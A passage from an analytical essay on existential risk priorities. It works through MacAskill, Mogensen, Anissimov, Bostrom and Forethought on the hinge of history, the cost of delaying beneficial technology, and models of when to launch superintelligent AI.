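MacAskill also makes a statistical argument, based on the idea that you should start by reasoning as if you were picked at random from everyone who will ever live. Suppose there will be a trillion trillion people, as there might be if humanity settles the galaxy. Your chance of being among the million most influential is then one in a million trillion, about the same as being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people, the chance is still only one in 100 million.

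Strong evidence can overcome a low starting probability, but raising one in 100 million to one in ten would take evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. MacAskill writes that a clinical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance favours its hypothesis by a factor of about 3, and that statisticians regard a factor of 100 as decisive. He doubts that the arguments for a time of perils come close to a factor of 10 million, because they are informal. If a chain of such arguments leads people to conclude that they are among the most influential who will ever live, he thinks it more likely that they have made a mistake than that they are right.

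Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that MacAskill's version of the hypothesis, which assumes a vast future population, is not the claim most people have in mind. If we knew MacAskill's version to be true, we would know that humanity was not about to die out, so preventing extinction this century would not be urgent. Parfit's point, however, was that humanity's survival is in doubt.

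Doubt about how many people are still to come can greatly raise the starting probability. Let N be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If N were known, the chance of being among the most influential million would be 1/N. If N is uncertain, Mogensen shows that the right starting probability is the average of 1/N over all its possible values, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average of N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation, which he puts at 7.7 billion people, is the last. This possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or one in 77,000, which is more than ten trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion. Raising the probability to one in ten would still require very strong evidence, about 8,600 times as likely if we were among the most influential million as if we were not.

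Nearly all the probability that the correction adds comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. The correction therefore supports the time of perils argument only in part, by making it easier to believe that people now alive are unusually influential among all those still to come. It doesn't make it easier to believe that they are unusually influential in a very long history, so anyone who claims that the next fifty years will determine the following million centuries still needs strong evidence to overcome a very low starting probability.

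But being early in history is also extremely unlikely by this kind of reasoning. If there will be a trillion trillion people, everyone alive today is still certainly among the first trillion. The important question is whether early people have unusual influence. MacAskill suggests they might, because humanity still lives on one planet, its population is small compared with what it could become, and technology is changing unusually fast. He concludes that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but sees no strong reason to single out those alive today.

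MacAskill also says it is not so clear that a time of perils would make the present the most important point in history. For example, if the risk were 10 per cent per century for the next five centuries and then vanished, we would be in a time of perils, but people in the third of those centuries might know more and be able to do more to reduce the risk than people can today.

MacAskill's other argument is based on the idea that people in the future will know more. If knowledge keeps growing, they should be able to do more good with the same resources. Educated Europeans in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and could have done nothing about an asteroid even if they had known of the danger. Even in 1970, nobody had developed the idea of nuclear winter. Mogensen objects that most of this evidence compares the present with the past, and does little to show whether influence rose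 steadily between earlier periods. The evidence also implies that the present is the most influential time so far, which should seem suspicious by MacAskill's own reasoning.

### What survival and past predictions can show

Suppose you think it equally likely that humanity faces no existential risk and that it faces a 10 per cent risk every fifty years. Surviving the next fifty years should raise your confidence that humanity is safe only from 50 to 53 per cent. After 500 years it should reach 74 per cent, and after about 1,400 years 95 per cent. People in 2076 will therefore learn much more about their safety from looking at which weapons and defences exist than from having survived.

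The same problem affects past predictions. In 2003, Rees gave humanity even odds of surviving the century, according to the more alarming reports of his view. If he meant extinction, and the risk were the same every year until 2100, humanity would have had about an 85 per cent chance of reaching 2026, so its survival is only slight evidence against his estimate.

Rees also bet on something less extreme, that bioterrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event beginning by the end of 2020. Such bets are more useful because people would still be alive to settle them. But even this one has been hard to settle, because scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

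Low probabilities are hard to test even when the event is clearly defined. The tournament's median expert gave a 1.2 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of people by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 0.25 per cent. If no such pandemic happens by then, the result will barely distinguish the two forecasts, because they gave it probabilities of 98.8 and 99.75 per cent. For 2050, the experts' median was 8 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1.5 per cent. Reaching 2050 without such a pandemic would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.07, while a pandemic of that size before then would favour the experts by a factor of about 5.

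High estimates for short periods are much easier to test. Marcus Williams's reported estimate of a 70 per cent risk within three years assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If humanity survived three years without either, that would favour a forecast of almost no risk over his by a factor of about 3.3, which is roughly as strong as the evidence from the clinical trial in MacAskill's comparison. If governments regulated AI or the companies agreed to slow down, survival would not test his forecast.

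Every prediction of extinction whose date has passed was wrong, but this is weak evidence about the present level of risk, because survivors would find the same record even in a very dangerous world. Failed predictions can still discredit a particular forecaster. If someone gave extinction a 90 per cent chance in each of five successive decades, and those forecasts were sound, humanity would have had only a one in 100,000 chance of surviving all five. A hundred people who all predict extinction in the same decade provide only one test, because their forecasts depend on the same outcome.

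Experts have also wrongly predicted that dangerous technologies would not work. Nielsen quotes William Leahy, the most senior American military officer of the Second World War and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, who said of the atomic bomb, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." A poor record of predicting which technologies will work is reason to doubt both confident forecasts of catastrophe and claims that the last dangerous invention will arrive by 2076.

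### Can the period be real if nobody knows when it ends?

The best general reason to expect the dangerous period to end is that the present rate of change cannot last. MacAskill notes that if the world economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10 million trillion times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. So growth must slow, and if the danger comes mainly from the speed of invention, the danger should decline too. MacAskill regards rapid change as the strongest argument for thinking that the present is unusually influential.

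This rules out ten thousand more years of growth like the last hundred, but not five hundred. After 500 years of growth at 2 per cent, the economy would be about 20,000 times its present size, which is extraordinary but not obviously impossible. A slowdown would also leave existing weapons in place. And it might delay the protection that space settlement could offer, since MacAskill thinks slower growth could keep people mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years.

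A vague boundary is less of a problem. The Industrial Revolution was a real period with enormous effects, even though nobody can name the day it ended. If existential risk fell gradually from 20 per cent per century to 0.01 per cent over several generations and stayed there, it would not matter that historians disagreed about when the dangerous period had ended.

A more serious difficulty is that we do not know whether the danger will end at all. Parents cannot say when a child's adolescence will end, but they know that it will, because they have seen other children grow up. Nobody has seen a civilisation pass through a time of perils, so there is no typical length to go by.

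Decision-makers can still take account of this uncertainty. In the table from *High risk, low reward*, with a post-window risk of 0.1 per cent, a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth 16 centuries if the window lasts two centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty centuries. Someone who gave the shorter window a one in ten chance and the longer one nine in ten should value the cut at about 1.7 centuries, which is seventeen times what it would be worth if the longer window were certain.

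## Why put risk reduction ahead of a beneficial technology?

Michael Anissimov wrote *Immortalist Utilitarianism* for people who, like him, wanted science to defeat ageing. He spends most of the essay defending that goal, then tells his readers to put their money into preventing extinction first.

Anissimov starts with a rough measure of happiness, giving five ordinary days 1,000 points and an 80-year life about 6 million. Someone who signs up for cryonics (freezing the body after death, in the hope that later doctors can revive it) might gain another 10,000 years, worth 744 million points. Even a one in 10,000 chance of this is worth 74,400 points, which he thinks could easily exceed the cost. A cure for ageing would be better still, because it would help everyone. He supposes that the research would cost about $50 million and have a 25 per cent chance of success. He also supposes that two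 decades after a success, five billion people would have a drug that let them live 5,000 years.

All this assumes that people survive to use the drug. Extinction would end cryonics, ageing research and every other project, so Anissimov calls its probability the "gateway function" that they must all pass through. This dependence on survival is, by itself, a weak reason to put survival first, because a 10 per cent chance of extinction before the cure arrived would reduce the expected value of ageing research by only a tenth.

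The size of the future is a much stronger reason. Anissimov supposes that quadrillions of people might live if humanity spreads through space, and that a million dollars might lower the probability of disaster by 0.0001 per cent. With one quadrillion future people, the million dollars would save a billion lives on average.

He leaves the comparison with ageing research to the reader, and on his figures it is surprisingly close. A million dollars is 2 per cent of the cost of the cure, and the cure has a 25 per cent chance of success, so the donor's expected share of the benefit is half a per cent. Half a per cent of 5,000 years for five billion people is 125 billion years of life. A billion future lives of 80 years each come to only 80 billion. Risk reduction does far more good if future people also live for 5,000 years, or if there are many more of them.

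Anissimov's last reason favours risk reduction more clearly. Once the risk is low, he expects companies to develop life extension anyway, because people will pay for it. A donor would then only bring the cure forward, and could not take credit for anything like 125 billion years. Nobody can sell the prevention of extinction like this, and he thinks people leave it to others, which he calls the "loafer problem".

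Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that safety from extinction is a public good, since a country that pays for it protects everyone else too. Even a world government would have too little incentive to pay, because most of the benefit would go to people not yet born. Those people might gladly pay to exist, but they have no way to.

The commercial argument is less convincing about timing, because demand may make an eventual cure likely without making it come soon. Early research on ageing is partly a public good too, since rivals can use its results, and Anissimov's readers would not have needed to donate if companies were already paying for it.

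His claim that few people work on risk dates from 2004, and writers have disagreed about how to measure this neglect. In 2012, Bostrom contrasted the number of academic papers on human extinction with the numbers on dung beetles and *Star Trek*. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, replies that a JSTOR search for "human extinction" finds 66,809 results, compared with 43,926 for "genocide", and accuses Bostrom's field of ignoring decades of work on preventing genocide. The first figure is probably misleading. JSTOR has 134,089 results for "extinction" alone, and half of them are unlikely to contain the phrase "human extinction", so the search may have counted articles in which the two words appear far apart. A paper that mentions extinction may also do nothing to prevent it. A donor today would need to know how much people now spend on prevention.

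### The cost of delay

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) reaches Anissimov's conclusion by starting with the best case for hurrying. Stars are already giving off energy that people could live on if they settled space, so every year of delay wastes some of it.

Nick Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time, and more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling it is delayed. If future people were simulated minds running on computers powered by the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives per second. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, might conclude that nothing matters more than faster technology.

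Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should come before speeding up technology, because extinction would lose everything that a delay would, plus all the later years. Galaxies last for billions of years, but people can realistically change the date of settling them by only years or decades. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

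If humanity would flourish for a billion years after settling space, an extra 1 per cent chance of getting there is worth 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years. A delay would therefore have to last about ten million years to cancel the gain. It would have to be somewhat longer if humanity might die out before settlement, because a delay does no harm if nobody survives to experience it.

This comparison depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people live in it. If the supercluster could hold a thousand times as many people, the loss from each year of delay would be a thousand times greater, but so would the loss from extinction.

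Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from delaying technology, which he thought enormous but less important than safety. Later writers often use the term for the loss that extinction would cause, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

### What is one percentage point worth?

Ten million years is the right figure only if later risk is extremely low. By Thorstad's formula, cutting this century's risk alone by one percentage point is worth 0.01/r centuries, where r is the risk per century. If r stays at 20 per cent, the cut is worth five years. If r falls to 0.1 per cent after this century, the cut is worth about 1,000 years. For it to be worth ten million years, r would have to fall to about one in ten million.

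These are years of life for all of humanity at today's level. Each year of delay usually loses less than one such year, because people go on living while they wait. Suppose a cure for ageing would make every later year of human life worth 50 per cent more. Delaying it by ten years would lose the equivalent of five years at today's level. The cure would also make survival worth 50 per cent more, so if the danger never ended, removing one percentage point of risk would be worth 7.5 years, enough to justify a delay of 15 years. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of later risk.

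| Risk per century after this one | Value of removing one percentage point now | Delay it would justify |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 15 years |
| 1% | 100 years | 300 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 3,000 years |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 30,000 years |
| One in ten million | 10 million years | 30 million years |

If the danger is permanent, a policy that removed one percentage point of risk but delayed the cure by twenty years would do more harm than good. If the risk later falls to 0.1 per cent, no delay that a government could plausibly cause would outweigh the gain. Someone who thinks this fall has only a one in ten chance of happening, and otherwise expects the danger to last forever, should still value removing the percentage point at about 105 years of life at today's level.

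The length of delay that is justified depends less on the technology's benefit than on the later risk. If the cure made life only 10 per cent better, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of 55 years under permanent danger, or 11,000 years with a later risk of 0.1 per cent. If the cure made life vastly better, those delays would shrink towards five years and 1,000 years. They could not go lower, because a better life also makes extinction a greater loss.

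The calculations assume that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, that people's lives are good on the whole, and that a year counts equally whenever someone lives it. If we counted each year 1 per cent less than the year before, an endless future would be worth only about 100 present years, and cutting risk by one percentage point would be worth only one year. Except in its first row, the table also assumes that this is the last dangerous century. If a risk of 20 per cent per century lasted five centuries before falling to 0.1 per cent, the gain would be about 400 years instead of 1,000, because humanity might not survive the other four centuries.

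The argument's most disputable assumption is that delaying the technology doesn't change the danger, because some technologies might bring safety sooner. Bostrom also counts everyone who might ever live, and he accepts that people who care only about particular individuals would have more reason to develop the technology quickly.

### Technologies that both rescue and endanger

People can pursue both a cure for ageing and a safety programme, though the two may compete for money and scientists. The choice is harder when the beneficial technology is itself the source of the danger. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) considers technologies that would greatly improve human life if they worked but might end civilisation if they failed.

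He compares the decision to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was poor and dying of a treatable illness might accept. How much risk is worth taking therefore depends on how bad life would be otherwise. Physicists faced a version of this dilemma in 1945, when some feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance was extremely small, although their report called for further work. The test went ahead.

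One of Baum's examples is stratospheric geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting particles high in the atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles last only about five or ten years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped this work, temperatures would rise quickly just as the survivors were trying to recover. Baum thinks this double catastrophe could cause human extinction.

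The danger of such an interruption is a state risk, because it lasts as long as the planet needs cooling. Baum cites an estimate that the chance of nuclear war is 0.1 to 1 per cent each year. Over 200 years of geoengineering, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be 18 to 87 per cent, though not every war would stop the programme.

Baum suggests that if civilisation could survive ordinary global warming but not a sudden halt to geoengineering, it may be best to abstain, however painful the warming and however unlikely the halt. This seems too strong. Suppose geoengineering added a one in a million chance of extinction. The expected loss would be about five weeks of human life at today's level if the risk after this century were 0.1 per cent per century, or between four and five hours if the danger were permanent. Either loss could be well worth accepting to prevent a century of severe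 heat, floods and crop failures. The case for abstaining would be much stronger if the added risk were 1 per cent.

Artificial general intelligence (AI able to reason across as many subjects as people can) is a harder case, because it might also remove other dangers. Baum imagines a case where the AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying from something else without it. If the AI would prevent all the other disasters, launching it raises the chance of survival from 40 to 50 per cent, so a society that cares only about survival should launch it.

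The example leaves out a third choice, which is to wait and make the AI safer. If waiting carried a 10 per cent chance of some other catastrophe but cut the danger from the AI to 30 per cent, the chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Waiting would be a mistake if it carried a 40 per cent chance of such a catastrophe and made the AI no safer. Deciding whether to wait therefore requires an estimate of what waiting would achieve, as well as of the technology's benefits and dangers.

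Baum counts fusion power, space settlement and sustainable design among the technologies that don't pose this dilemma, although other writers think space settlement would be dangerous. A cure for ageing probably belongs on the list too, since there is no obvious way it could kill everyone, but it could still have bad political effects. Forethought uses a single immortal dictator as an example of how the future could go wrong, whereas today even a cruel government's supporters can at least expect its leader to die.

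### Can money or effort reduce the risk?

Reducing the risk could be extremely valuable, but funding it would still be a poor use of money if nobody knew how to do it. Anissimov guesses that people may prefer to fund life extension because they think they have little influence over the risk, think the risk is tiny, or fear seeming obsessed with doomsday. He never explains how a million dollars would lower the probability of disaster by 0.0001 per cent.

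At Anissimov's price, reducing risk by one percentage point would cost $10 billion. Even on the highest estimate of the biological risk, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme would remove only 0.02 percentage points, which works out to $12.5 trillion per percentage point, or 1,250 times Anissimov's price. Neither price is based on a measured reduction in risk, and such a small reduction would be hard to measure.

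Thorstad shows that the cost also depends heavily on the size of the original danger. Another estimate for the same programme puts the biological risk at between 1.6 in a million and 8 in 100,000 per century. If the total risk stays at 20 per cent per century and the programme works only in this one, a year of life costs between $60,000 and $3.1 million. If the danger ends after this century, leaving a risk of 0.1 per cent, the cost falls to between about $310 and $15,600. Even if the period of danger is short, then, a programme this expensive against so small a risk is worse value than the best global health charities, which need about $100 per year of life.

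Some risks are cheaper to address. Thorstad reports an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that early searches for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s cost 14 cents for each life saved. The figure counts future lives, so it also depends on humanity having a long future. But astronomers know how to look for asteroids, while researchers have no equally clear method for making a superintelligent machine safe.

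Efforts to reduce risk can also increase it. Bostrom points out that people cannot learn from an extinction, so they must act before one happens. Governments acting this early may use speculative threats to justify attacking other countries or building oppressive security services, and this may increase the risk. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, it achieves on average only a fifth of the reduction its supporters hope for.

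Anissimov's own recommendations show how hard it is to choose. He lists the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence among the groups working to prevent existential risk, but the institute then described its sole purpose as creating greater-than-human intelligence. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and now campaigns against the plan that a donor who followed his advice in 2004 was paying for. The money may still have helped, since the institute might not have recognised the danger without working on the problem.

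### A single donor and a whole society

In 2003, Bostrom wrote that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first four priorities. That could be good advice for the next donor but not a sensible way to set a country's budget, because the best projects get funded first and later spending achieves less.

As an invented example, suppose the first $10 billion spent on safety removes one percentage point of risk, and each further $10 billion removes half as much as the one before. With eight billion people alive, a society facing permanent danger should stop after about $90 billion, because the next $10 billion would cost more than $100 for each year of life gained. If the risk were going to fall to 0.1 per cent after this century, each percentage point would be worth 200 times as much, but the society should still stop after about $170 billion, which would leave plenty of money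 for ageing research.

Returns fall quickly in this example, and they might fall more slowly in practice. But the example shows that a society need not spend all its money on a kind of work, even if that work is very valuable. Whether a particular donor should give to safety depends on how much others have already spent on it. If others have neglected it, as Anissimov thought, the next donation may do a lot of good.

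A scientist deciding whether to switch to safety work has to consider ability as well as money. Suppose a scientist could bring a cure for ageing forward by one day, and the cure again made later life worth 50 per cent more. If the danger is permanent, switching is better only if it would lower this century's risk by more than about one in 550,000. If the later risk is 0.1 per cent, one in 110 million is enough. These are very small reductions, but a biologist with no useful skills for safety work might still not achieve them, and could perhaps do more by donating part of their salary.

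### Does the argument prove too much?

An argument seems mistaken if it implies that people should ignore a famine to reduce the probability of extinction by a tiny amount. Bostrom came close to accepting such a conclusion in 2013, when he wrote that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives.

Whether that is true depends on the window. If each person saved lives another 40 years, saving a billion people adds 40 billion years of life. With eight billion people alive and a permanent risk of 20 per cent per century, removing one percentage point of risk adds the same amount. If the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century, removing a two-hundredth of a percentage point is enough. If it is one in ten million per century, as Bostrom's ten million years requires, a reduction of one in 200 million is enough.

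The conclusion is therefore much less alarming if the danger lasts, but anyone who simply adds up expected lives has to accept it if the future is very long and safe. They can reply that nobody faces exactly this choice, but that does not explain why the billion people would have no stronger claim if somebody did.

Bostrom calls the principle a rule of thumb, not an absolute rule, for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he accepts that morality includes other goals. Thorstad lists several that might take priority, including people's rights and the duty to repair past injustice. A parent can also reasonably feed a hungry child before donating to pandemic research.

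Helping people now may also reduce existential risk. Baum argues that desperate societies are more likely to gamble on dangerous technology, so reducing poverty and global warming could make a reckless launch of advanced AI less tempting. Bostrom thinks that saving a billion lives would almost certainly change existential risk by enough to outweigh the direct benefit, but he does not say whether the risk would rise or fall. Donors should be careful with such arguments, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to relieve poverty were also the best way to prevent extinction. Someone who values poverty relief for its own sake has reason to support it either way.

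### Is survival enough?

Forethought rejects maxipok, Bostrom's rule that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Humanity could survive for a very long time under unjust institutions, and a permanent loss too small to count as existential would still be enormous.

Suppose that terrorists could soon make biological weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian control would make the future 5 per cent worse forever. The expected value of the future would be 95 per cent of what it could be with the world government and 99 per cent without it. Under maxipok, we should choose the world government even though it lowers the future's expected value.

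Forethought separates the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Using b for doing nothing and x for taking some action, the value the action adds is:

(P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

The first part is the gain from greater safety, and the second is the gain from a better future. For the world government, the first is 0.01K and the second is −0.05K, where K is the value of the future without that government. The total is a loss of 4 per cent of K.

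By the same formula, if humanity has an 80 per cent chance of survival, making the whole surviving future 1.25 per cent better is worth as much as raising that chance by one percentage point. This is true whether the future lasts five centuries or a million, because a longer future raises the value of both in the same proportion.

Maxipok would be right if surviving futures were nearly all equally good, because people could then improve the future only by making survival more likely. Forethought considers three reasons to expect this. First, people might eventually discover what is good and act on it, but a dictator could learn what is good and not care. Second, there might be a limit to how good any future can be, which most surviving societies would approach. But the limit would have to be well above the present and still within easy reach of most later societies, and it would not prevent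 some futures from being terrible. Third, the best use of resources might be so much better than any other that a future without it would be nearly worthless. Even then, different groups might control different parts of space, with some using their share well and others wasting it, so the total value could fall anywhere between very little and the best possible.

Forethought's case is weakest on whether people alive today can improve the future permanently. A reform that made life 1.25 per cent better for only one of the next thousand centuries would be worth about a thousandth as much as one that lasted for all of them, and most laws and customs don't last even one century. Forethought replies that AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that whoever first settled a distant star system might be able to defend it forever. It thinks such a permanent lock-in of power or values is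 at least as likely this century as extinction.

That estimate is a judgement, and anyone who doubts that institutions could stay fixed for a million years has reason to reject it. But they should also doubt that AI will permanently suppress the other dangers, since both predictions require machines to follow their instructions for longer than any government has lasted.

Even if Forethought is right, a cure for ageing does not automatically become a higher priority. Forethought favours spreading power over advanced AI among several countries and companies, deciding what rights digital minds should have, and preventing anyone from claiming space resources too early. These choices might affect every later century. If companies will eventually produce a cure anyway, getting it ten years sooner mainly affects those ten years.

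## Does the answer change if only people now alive count?

For people already alive, a ten-year delay can mean a cure arrives too late. Bostrom conceded in "Astronomical Waste" that anyone who cares only about particular individuals has more reason to hurry. He works out how much more in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026).

Suppose a government postpones a cure for ageing by fifty years to make humanity safer. On the impersonal view, the delay loses very little if the future is long. If the later risk is 0.1 per cent per century and the cure makes life 50 per cent better, cutting risk by a sixtieth of a percentage point is enough to justify the delay.

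On the person-affecting view, the same delay is a disaster. About half of the people now alive are over 30, and most of them would be dead by 2076, when even the youngest of them would be over 80.

Bostrom puts the number of deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76 per cent of the world's population. If a cure prevented all of these deaths, getting it a year sooner would save as many people as cutting the risk of extinction by 0.76 percentage points. The true figure is lower, because a cure for ageing would not stop accidents. On the impersonal view, with the same later risk of 0.1 per cent, a year's delay needs to cut the risk by only a three-thousandth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Counting only people now alive therefore raises the reduction needed to justify a year's delay by a factor of about 2,000.

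Preventing extinction still matters on the person-affecting view, but a long delay now needs a very large reduction in risk to justify it.

### Roulette or surgery

Bostrom's paper is about superintelligent AI, which might cure ageing but might also kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison between building such AI and playing Russian roulette. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the patient will eventually die of the disease.

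His simplest model compares only two options, launching superintelligent AI now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left without it. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

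The general rule also allows for a change in the quality of life. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life. Launching is better than never launching if:

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1 to 98.6 per cent. If AI adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60 instead of 40, the threshold falls to 33 per cent, or to 67 per cent if life is also twice as good.

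The 97 per cent figure depends almost entirely on the assumptions that success brings 1,400 years of life and that each year counts fully. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, 1,400 expected years are worth only about 33 present years and 40 are worth about 18, so the threshold falls to 44 per cent. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of bringing the cure that gives people the longer life, the threshold would be 77 per cent without discounting and about 7 per cent with it.

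### Waiting for a safer launch

Like Baum's example, the choice between now and never leaves out waiting for a safer AI. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of a launch decline by a fixed proportion each year. If the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, the expected years of life from launching after t years are:

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first part is the life people have before the launch. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, multiplied by their chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), or immediately if it is already lower.

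If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, people should launch when the risk falls to about 19 per cent. At 50 per cent a year, they should wait until it falls to about 3 per cent, because each year of waiting removes so much risk. At 1 per cent a year, they should launch at 69 per cent, because most of them would die before the risk fell much further. The longest waits therefore come from moderate progress. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is zero at 1 per cent progress a year, 9.4 years at 10 per cent, 3.9 years at 50 per cent and 1.7 years at 90 per cent.

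The table shows the waits that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives for progress of 10 per cent a year, adding one assumption at a time.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
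| Life also twice as good after launch | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
| People also averse to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add, while the prospect of a better life after the launch favours hurrying. Risk aversion also favours waiting. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, so he gives each extra year slightly less value than the one before.

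These waits are much shorter than fifty years, but the model can also give long ones. With a starting risk of 80 per cent, progress of 1 per cent a year and 3 per cent discounting, the best wait is 76 years. Most people now alive would be dead by then, but they would still do better to live out ordinary lives than to gamble.

Even the best schedule leaves a lot of risk. Under the assumptions in the last row, if the risk starts at 50 per cent or more, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to about 21 per cent. Nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk, so the waits illustrate how the factors interact but are poor evidence for any actual date.

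The model also overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year. The real figure is 0.76 per cent, because the world's population is young and most of its deaths are decades away. At the real rate, with safety improving by 10 per cent a year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 per cent instead of 19. From a starting risk of 20 per cent, that takes eleven years instead of eight months. The best wait would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still several years.

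### Move quickly, then pause

Bostrom's more elaborate model has two phases. The first lasts until someone can build artificial general intelligence. The second is a deliberate pause between having the system and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the real system and use its help.

He assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, then by 25 per cent over the next year, and more slowly after that. This removes almost half of the risk in the first 16 months. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, which he uses for the first phase in some scenarios, the same reduction would take more than twelve years.

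The best pause is therefore short. If the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, people should pause for about nine months if the risk starts at 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 50 per cent, and five years if it starts at 95 per cent. None of his eight scenarios gives a pause longer than 6.3 years.

If people could also speed up the first phase, many of them should. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system is ten years away by default and the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent, the best plan is to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

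The advice to hurry depends on rapid safety progress at the start of the pause. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system than from earlier ones, they would lose little by doing the safety work before finishing it. The advice also assumes that they can keep the finished system contained while they study it.

Someone must also be able to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors, since this needs no new law and ends by itself. But he writes that any lead is now only months, so a developer that stopped for 1.3 years would probably lose it. A pause longer than the lead would need competitors or governments to cooperate.

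He lists fourteen ways this could go wrong. The work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power might keep growing during the pause and make progress explosive once the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent. He discusses the global ban on advanced AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks such a ban, enforced internationally, might avoid a military race but would be especially likely to become permanent and could lead towards a global totalitarian system.

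Bostrom also considers tests that show whether a system is dangerous. In one scenario, testing doubles the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years because systems that keep passing can be launched sooner, but the average risk rises slightly. Tests help only if the people in charge will delay a launch when a system fails.

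### The old and the young

People now alive have conflicting interests, which an average hides. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying each year should accept an AI launch once the risk falls to about 32 per cent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that AI is supposed to provide. If she cares only about living long, she gains nothing from a launch this year and should wait as long as she stays that healthy.

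Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick, poor or unhappy generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians think it should, the best launch date is earlier.

One opposing view is that about 70 years make a full life and later years add little. On this view, an early launch mainly endangers young people who have not yet had their share. Bostrom replies that later years seem worth less now because old people are often ill and lonely, which a cure for ageing would change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

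### If medicine cured ageing first

Bostrom makes one exception to his advice. If people became confident that ordinary medicine would reduce age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligent AI, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Waiting fifty years would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten does today. In his model, about a fifth of the people now alive would die during those fifty years, compared with 71 per cent at the present rate.

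Such long waits are also best only if people value later years highly. In one scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rate. If the death rate fell as low as AI could make it, the best pause would be 6.3 years with 3 per cent discounting and 14.9 years with 1.5 per cent.

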